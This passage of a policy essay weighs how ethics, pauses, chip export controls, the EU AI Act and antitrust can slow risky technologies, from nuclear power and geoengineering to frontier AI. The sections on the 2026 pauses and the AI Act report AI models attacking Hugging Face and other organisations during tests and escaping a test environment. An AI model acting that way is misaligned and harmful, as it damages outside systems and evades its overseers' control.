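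The model holds p constant. In practice a technology usually gets cheaper, and actors who hesitated at first become more willing. If each actor's probability starts at 5 per cent and doubles every year, the average wait is 1.8 years with ten actors and 2.4 with five. Persuading half of the ten to hold back therefore adds about seven months to the wait, instead of nearly two years. The model also leaves out newcomers, imitators and people who change their minds, as Google did about weapons. It doesn't cover who goes first either, which matters if the careful developers are the ones who hold back.

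These omissions make restraint look more effective than it is. But the model also leaves out a way that restraint could lower p. If few people build a technology, nobody learns to build it cheaply and investors lose interest.

### Technologies that people passed up

The research group AI Impacts runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects possible cases in which somebody might have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms to others. The project does not count a company that drops a product because the product might bankrupt the company.

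Jeffrey Heninger investigated geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials for AI Impacts. The project's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. It estimates a loss of $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year for the countries that restricted nuclear power. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, but even at the low end the amounts at stake are large enough to tempt a company or a government.

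AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes much of the restraint to social norms, especially the norm of obeying regulators. It also points out that regulators lean towards refusing approval, because people blame them for approving something dangerous but seldom for blocking something useful.

AI Impacts' main doubt about its own cases is that nobody knows who could have kept the money. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everyone, but the company that owns the reactor can't charge them for it. The problem is even clearer with cooling the planet, since countries that paid nothing would benefit too. The group therefore can't say whether the temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

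This doubt weakens the comparison with AI considerably, because an AI company charges its customers directly. AI Impacts expects AI's value to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. It notes that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger everyone. If so, regulating AI only as effectively as nuclear power would be inadequate, because nuclear regulation slowed construction without ending it.

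### How nuclear power stopped getting cheaper

Nuclear power is the best example of how blocking a technology's use can also slow its development. Until about 1970, the cost of building a plant fell by a roughly constant fraction each time total capacity doubled, as is usual for a new technology. Then public opposition and safety rules raised costs, so companies built fewer plants and tried fewer small experimental designs. As a result, they learned less about building cheaply and safely, and plants stayed expensive, which gave utilities another reason not to order them. AI Impacts estimates that safety oversight has made building a plant in the United States ten times as expensive.

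Opposition to nuclear power began locally. A Californian utility abandoned a planned reactor at Bodega Bay in 1964, after residents and scientists objected that it would stand close to the San Andreas Fault. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany decided to close its plants after the Fukushima accident in 2011. France kept using nuclear power for most of its electricity, so the norm against it never became global.

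Opposition was only one of the causes. American demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made it hard to finance plants that took ten years to build. The energy researcher Arnulf Grubler found in 2010 that construction costs had also risen in France, even though the government wanted reactors and kept ordering them. Evidently, building more reactors does not lower their cost as reliably as building more solar panels does.

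Still, nuclear power shows that delay can do more than postpone a technology. When a delay stops investment and experience from accumulating, the technology may remain too expensive to compete for half a century. Many people consider the result in this case a disaster, because utilities burned coal instead and the pollution killed people.

AI would be harder to hold back in this way. AI Impacts is unsure how far limits on deployment would slow dangerous AI, since a laboratory can develop a system and use it internally without selling it. But leading developers pay for their data centres partly with revenue from customers and partly with investors' money, which depends on the prospect of more customers. A lasting loss of sales would therefore slow their research even if no rule restricted it. Refusing to sell one product to one customer, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, causes a far smaller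 loss.

### Geoengineering before and after the taboo

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, usually with fine particles in the stratosphere. Volcanoes do this naturally. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so. In 1974, the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko proposed doing it deliberately. AI Impacts estimates that it might cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year, about a thousandth of what it might be worth.

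For three decades, climate scientists hardly worked on the idea. Many feared that the prospect of a cheap fix would weaken the case for cutting emissions, and that even studying the idea would make it respectable.

That taboo ended in August 2006, when the journal Climatic Change published an essay by Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer. Crutzen thought attempts to cut emissions had gone so badly that scientists should study sulphur particles as a possible emergency measure. Some colleagues had urged him not to publish. AI Impacts credits the editor of a major climate journal with breaking the taboo, and reports that papers on geoengineering increased more than twentyfold within two years. The taboo had depended on the opinion of a small and deferential community, so one or two prestigious members were able to end it.

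Most of the new research took place on computers. Scientists who wanted to work outdoors had much more trouble. The first prominent attempt was SPICE, the British project that helped Jack Stilgoe and his colleagues develop responsible innovation. Its engineers planned to test a hose and balloon by pumping water to a height of one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and spraying it into the air. The water could not have affected the climate.

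In 2011 a review panel asked the SPICE team to consult the public more, and the research councils funding the project postponed the test. Environmental groups campaigned against it. The following year the project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled the test, citing the absence of rules for such experiments and a patent application that people connected with the project had filed on similar technology. The laboratory and computer work continued.

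Harvard University's SCoPEx experiment would have released up to about two kilograms of mineral dust at an altitude of about 20 kilometres and measured how it behaved. The team first wanted to test its balloon over northern Sweden in June 2021, with no particles on board. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected together with Swedish environmental groups. They said nobody had consulted them and that the technology was too dangerous to develop. SCoPEx's own advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the Swedish public had discussed the project. The balloon never flew, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

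By then private companies had entered the field. In April 2022 the entrepreneur Luke Iseman released two balloons in Baja California, Mexico, each with a few grams of sulphur dioxide, without asking permission and without instruments to record what happened to the gas. His company, Make Sunsets, sells "cooling credits" to fund more releases. In January 2023 the Mexican government announced it would ban such experiments, and Make Sunsets moved its launches to the United States.

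Stardust Solutions, founded in 2023, is a more serious business. Its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, is a former deputy chief scientist of Israel's atomic energy commission. In October 2025 it raised $60 million to develop its own reflective particle and the equipment to spread it. At the time it had not published what the particle was made of. The company says it will work only for governments and within the rules they set.

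The argument that campaigners stopped the accountable scientists and left the field to people who answer only to investors is stronger for Stardust than for Make Sunsets. Make Sunsets needed only a weather balloon and some sulphur. It did no serious research, and a Harvard experiment would have done little to discourage Iseman. But if universities had openly tested particles during the 2010s, governments would now have public data to judge Stardust's claims against, and a secret particle would be worth less.

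Even for Stardust, the cancelled experiments are only part of the explanation, because continued warming and high emissions would have attracted investors anyway. Public research also continued. In 2025 ARIA, a British government agency, announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments.

The delay had a different drawback. AI Impacts points out that people opposed experiments partly because nobody had shown geoengineering to be safe, but nobody could show this partly because of the lack of experiments. Opponents can fairly reply that a few kilograms of dust can't reveal what a planet-wide programme would do to the monsoon, or settle which country should control the global temperature. But those political questions needed answers too, and governments made little use of the time. More than a decade after Watson complained about the lack of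 rules, even a Swiss proposal for the UN Environment Assembly to set up an expert group on the subject failed.

No one has yet cooled the climate on purpose, so the norm against it has held on the most important measure. It is unclear how much of this restraint is due to the norm, because the worst effects of warming and most of the temptation to intervene are still to come.

### From GPT-2 to today's open-weight models

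AI developers have experimented with delaying releases since at least February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released smaller versions over the following months so that researchers could study the risks.

In June a student in Germany, Connor Leahy, announced he had built his own copy of GPT-2. After talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, he decided not to publish it. In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published theirs, which they had trained for about $50,000 worth of computing. The norm of withholding had held in only one of the two cases, and the full delay lasted about six months. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse. The episode shows how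 quickly others can catch up, but because GPT-2 was weak by present standards, it provides little evidence about the value of withholding something dangerous.

Today the equivalent question is how soon someone publishes the weights of a model as capable as the best private ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag for each major open-weight model as the time since a publicly available private model first matched its score. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 because nobody had released a better open-weight model.

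Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months in data from January to May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on his measure of hacking skills, with earlier private models. *How far behind are open models?* found, across 17 benchmarks, that open-weight models looked better on tests whose questions were public. Their developers may have trained on those questions or tuned the models for them, so the private tests are probably a better guide.

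| Comparison | Lag behind the private frontier |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Best American open-weight model, same day (Raschka) | 177 days |
| Average, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Hacking skills (Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

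All these figures probably understate how long a careful developer has, because they count from a private model's public release. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. About eight months passed, for example, between Anthropic's first Mythos models and its statement that GLM-5.3 nearly matched them.

Eight months is enough time to repair a lot of software, but most legislatures take longer to pass a law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. A developer that withholds a model in the hope that a law will pass therefore needs the law to be nearly ready, or other developers to withhold their models too.

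### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed model training, which is earlier and more costly than stopping just before release. OpenAI went first. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had stopped some reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, after its models attacked Hugging Face's systems during a test in July. Liu's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026) reported that some of the work had by then resumed, but the largest planned run was still on hold while OpenAI studied smaller ones. Sam Altman still expected the next model to appear soon, and said the pause would affect later releases.

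OpenAI used the August pause to build a monitoring system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. But on 20 September a model escaped its test environment again, and Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security upgrades made since July had been insufficient.

The second pause was broader. It covered training, evaluation and any tool use by the newest generation of models inside the company, though ChatGPT's customers noticed nothing, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned a new one with more work on alignment. The pause ended on 1 October, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access, a safeguard the company did not have in the summer.

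Some Chinese readers whom Liu quotes suspected that the pauses were a marketing exercise, or a respectable excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and outsiders had no way to check. The timing makes a pure publicity stunt less likely, since investors were already complaining that OpenAI's revenue was growing too slowly. But like OpenAI's other safety changes that year, the pauses followed accidents, so they are weak evidence of what ethical principles alone can achieve.

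On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. By the company's account, no accident prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter on the post asked whether Anthropic had merely finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose the delay if it were a sham.

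The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, estimated how much the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median of two to three days. The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep testing ideas during the six weeks and start the January run with better methods than they had in November, which recovers most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

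Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei's legislative proposals include a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated how both waits would affect two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
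|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up while AI speeds its own progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The second row assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in an AI model, which Lifland calls generous. All the figures are medians of wide ranges from a forecasting model. The AI Futures Project also wants a much longer pause, so small numbers suit its argument. The comparison between the measures is still informative. A two-week wait before using a model does more than a six-week wait before training one, because it interrupts the process in which each model helps build the next.

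The mathematician Olle Häggström was more critical of the offer. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumed for the sake of argument that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to a delay of 12 weeks.

These criticisms are fair if the aim is to postpone dangerous AI, but Anthropic gave a different reason for its six-week delay. If the company starts training in January with weights that are much harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it postponed dangerous AI by no more than a couple of days. To judge that, outsiders would need to know what security work Anthropic finished during the delay and whether it would have finished that work anyway.

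Amodei and Lifland disagree more deeply about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks very small by slowing down, and rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, far longer than America's lead over China, so he wants a pause followed by an international agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. If Lifland is right, the 2026 pauses were useful mainly as practice.

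### Whether a pause stores up trouble

One objection to long pauses is that hardware keeps improving while training is stopped. When the pause ends, developers can use all the accumulated chips at once, and AI may advance in one abrupt jump instead of in steps that people have time to study. Altman made a version of this argument in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), where he favoured building powerful AI sooner partly because less spare computing power would be available for a sudden leap.

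The problem grows with the length of the pause. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power available for training doubles every year. After a six-week pause, developers would have only about 8 per cent more than when they stopped. After five years, they would have 32 times as much. The objection is therefore weak against anything OpenAI or Anthropic did in 2026, but much stronger against a delay until 2040.

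Supporters of a long pause can reply that chip production would slow. Companies order chips because they expect to train and sell better models. If they could not do so for years, many would cancel their orders, and manufacturers would build fewer factories and learn less about making chips cheaply, much as happened with reactors. Progress in methods would also slow, because researchers test new ideas by training models. Governments could also end the pause by gradually raising the permitted amount of computing. During the pause, safety researchers could work on existing models, so knowledge of how to control AI would accumulate along with the hardware.

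This reply is convincing only if the pause is broad and investors expect it to last. If one company stops training while its rivals continue, manufacturers will sell the chips to somebody else. If everyone expects the pause to end next year, companies have a strong incentive to stockpile chips. And if training stops while other research goes on, as in Anthropic's six weeks, better methods accumulate even when chips do not. Avoiding an abrupt restart would require limits on computing power that apply to every large developer, including those that see no ethical reason to slow down.

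## Whether binding rules reach those whom ethics does not

Limits on computing power that apply to every large developer would have to be set by law. Law is the usual remedy when ethics proves too weak, but the bypass critique also applies to it, because a developer determined enough to ignore an ethicist may also break the law, move abroad or work in secret.

Sterri and Skjelbred favour a ban on frontier AI research, but in *Automation and Its Discontents* they say that a ban only on deploying AI would probably not stop research, because investors could keep funding it while they looked for ways round the ban or campaigned against it. Yet in reply to a different objection, they argue that investors will stop funding AI unless they expect a profit. Both claims may be true, since investors might wait out a ban of two years but not one of several decades.

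### What law adds

A large enough penalty removes the gain that leads every actor to build in the game Dasdan describes. Suppose a company expects to earn an extra $2 billion from a forbidden system, and regulators have a 50 per cent chance of catching it. The fine then has to exceed $4 billion for the company to expect a loss. A law with small fines and few inspectors may restrain the company little more than a code of ethics would. An order to withdraw the product can work better than a fine, because the company loses the income it broke the law to get.

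Inspection also helps developers who would hold back if they knew others were doing the same. An inspector could supply the evidence about rivals that Anthropic's commitment to delay depends on. A law puts the same burden on competitors, so a careful company can support a rule it would not follow alone.

Four groups may still escape.

| Who may escape | Why | What may still reach them |
|---|---|---|
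| Foreign developers | National law mostly stops at the border | Loss of customers or imported chips |
| Secret projects | Inspectors don't know where to look | Records of chip sales and electricity use, whistleblowers |
| States | Governments exempt themselves | Other governments' sanctions and export controls |
| Users of published models | Nobody can recall the copies | Penalties for particular uses |

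The last group is hard to monitor as well as to stop. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control. They found that a small number of cloud providers handle most of the traffic to the most capable models, so monitors can look there. Outsiders can see less as users move models onto their own machines, and inspectors looking for forbidden uses would have the same difficulty.

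### Chips as a chokepoint

A developer trains a language model by having it predict enormous quantities of text and adjusting its parameters to reduce the errors. A leading model has hundreds of billions of parameters or more, so training it requires far more arithmetic than ordinary processors can do in a reasonable time. Developers instead use tens of thousands of specialised chips, linked so that they can constantly exchange results. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Governments with influence over these three companies can keep the hardware from a developer without having to persuade it.

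The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the restrictions did not bar Chinese companies from renting the chips in other countries. In early November 2026, Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips to use remotely in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). A rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to close this gap, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls (BIS, 2026).

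According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, to get a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo, as well as their foreign subsidiaries. Data centres that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence. Because of the risk of diversion, sellers now also need licences to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American customers.

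"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, would reach the threshold. Linked data centres count as one, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by spreading a training cluster over several of them. It might still rent smaller amounts of computing power from unconnected data centres, which would be enough to run models or test ideas but awkward for training a leading model.

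The rule's weakest point may be that it requires knowledge. American export law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but officials still have to prove it, perhaps through a chain of brokers and subsidiaries. The rule also formally abolished a control on exporting models' trained parameters. The Biden administration had introduced that control in January 2025, and the Trump administration had declined to enforce it.

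Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, might have to postpone its GLM-5.5 model until 2027. People close to these companies may exaggerate the damage, hoping Washington will relent. But computing power was already scarce in China in November, when users of DeepSeek's free service complained of daily caps and the company cut off long conversations (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). If Moonshot's estimate is right, the rule would slow a determined developer considerably without stopping it.

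### Ways round the chip controls

The simplest way to evade an export control is to obtain the banned chips anyway. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with banned Nvidia chips and using others in Thailand, probably to train its models (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). The company also reportedly evaded China's own import controls (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). Bloomberg later described documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned chips inside China, but Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Such servers usually hold eight chips, so the deal would have supplied about 256, far fewer than a leading model needs.

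American prosecutors have caught some smugglers. In December 2025 they announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Nobody knows how many other chips have been smuggled out.

Developers can also get more from the chips they have. In November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, by the company's account, performs as well as models with two to three trillion. Efficiency gains like this also help American developers, who have more chips. Export controls may therefore preserve an American lead for years without keeping any particular dangerous ability from other countries for long.

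A third method is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from universities into industry, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model into 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and it still requires computing power. An American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one of several factors.

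Distillation is generally legal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service. When American officials complained to Chinese regulators about distillation in July, the regulators defended it as a standard technique and made no firm commitments. Technical defences seem to have worked better than the complaint. The Business Times reported that American companies' safeguards against distillation contributed to GLM-5.5's delay.

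### The European Union's AI Act

Chip controls limit who can build a leading model, but not what its owner does with it. The EU's AI Act regulates both models and their uses, and it applies to foreign companies that offer AI systems in Europe. A developer in California can therefore avoid the Act only by giving up its European customers.

The Act prohibits some uses of AI, including systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways, certain kinds of social scoring, and the indiscriminate collection of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. On 2 December 2026 it also began to prohibit systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine for a prohibited use is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

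Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

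The first test of these powers concerns the summer's hacking incidents, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's into three other organisations. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Both developers voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which might open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

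The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the tests in which the models escaped. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the law would not apply to a dangerous model until its developer was ready to sell it, which would be too late for a model that could escape during training.

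There has been little enforcement under the Act. The Commission has requested information, but no fine against an AI developer is publicly known. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers took effect. By March, only eight member states had told the Commission which national authority would be its contact point, though the deadline was the previous August. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Similarly, in medicine, strong penalties for stem-cell clinics and missing trial results did little until authorities imposed them.

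### Agreements among governments

No country alone can regulate all the leading developers, so several governments have sought agreements. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Paris Call is therefore another piece of ethics-based governance, and the two most important governments, the United States and China, did not sign it. Neither did Google or Meta.

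In September, the United States and China instead announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

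The new chip control rule took effect the same week as the Shenzhen summit, and Chinese officials may reasonably see it as an attempt to win the race, which makes a joint limit harder to trust. But the rule also gives Washington something to offer, since China might accept inspections in return for chips.

Some American legislators want to go much further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both AI far beyond human ability and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Congress has not passed it. Critics, such as Reason in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), object that the precursor traits would cover AI already in use. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

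The bypass critique applies most strongly to a ban of this kind in one country, because developers elsewhere could continue. But American companies build most of the leading models, and Chinese developers learn partly from those models' answers, so an American ban would slow foreign developers too, though nobody can say by how much.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Companies could agree to slow AI development without waiting for governments, but American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If every leading developer delayed its next model, customers would have fewer products to choose from and might pay more for them.

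Good intentions do not protect an ethics rule that restricts competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics once barred members from competing on price because the society thought cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in 1978, holding that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers would have to show that the companies had agreed with one another, and public statements alone are weak evidence of that. A company may lawfully slow down by itself, explain why, and ask the government to make everyone do the same. But winning plaintiffs in antitrust cases collect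 triple damages, so even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a pause.

This complicates the remedy that Bostrom and colleagues propose for the unilateralist's curse, which depends on developers consulting one another. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable because companies could use a safety exemption to keep out smaller rivals. A law requiring the pause would avoid the antitrust problem, since each company would be obeying the government rather than a competitor.

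### Whether a rule has to stop everyone

A rule can reduce harms that accumulate even when some people break it. Critics often overlook this when they cite smuggled chips or unpaid fines as proof that a rule is pointless. European law has not shut down Clearview, but Swedish police had to pay a fine for using it, and each police force that avoids it spares the people it would have searched for.

The objection is more serious when a single developer could cause a catastrophe. Even then, a rule can help if it reduces that developer's chance of success. The earlier invented example had one determined actor and nine hesitant ones, with a 94 per cent chance that at least one would build the system. Persuading all nine to give up barely lowered that chance. Halving the determined actor's chance of success, perhaps by denying it chips, lowers the overall chance to 65 per cent, even if the other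 nine ignore the rule.

A 65 per cent chance of catastrophe would still be intolerable, and over several years the determined actor would probably succeed. Imperfect rules of this kind mostly delay catastrophe, and they can do harm if they bind only the careful developers. Dasdan judges AI less favourable to coordination than successful cases of arms control on most of eight dimensions. His ratings are qualitative judgements, but they are a fair reason not to expect AI rules to work as well as the chemical weapons inspections did.

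### How a campaign against face recognition became law

Ethics and law can compete, as critics of ethics washing point out. But legislators need someone to persuade them that a practice is wrong, as campaigners did with the AI Act.

In January 2020 a leaked Commission draft considered banning face recognition in public places for three to five years. The version published a month later dropped the idea. That autumn a coalition of civil rights groups started the Reclaim Your Face campaign, arguing that people should be able to walk through a city without being identified. Its formal petition fell far short of the million signatures that would have obliged the Commission to respond.

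The campaigners had more success with officials and legislators. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act included a ban on live face recognition by police in public places, with broad exceptions. Two months later the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to remove the exceptions and add a ban on collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet, as Clearview had done.

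National governments wanted live face recognition for their police and restored many of the exceptions in the final negotiations. Under the law that passed in 2024, police may use it to look for missing people and kidnapping victims, prevent an imminent terrorist attack, or find suspects in listed serious crimes. They generally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The ban on collecting faces survived, perhaps because few governments wanted to defend businesses that collect them.

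The ban on social scoring began in the expert group that wrote the Commission's AI ethics guidelines. One member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, helped to draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, which included social scoring by governments and lethal autonomous weapons. In *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), he accused the group of removing the phrase "red lines" under pressure from industry. Two years later the Commission proposed to outlaw social scoring, which few European companies or governments wanted to practise. The Act does not cover lethal autonomous weapons, because it exempts military systems.
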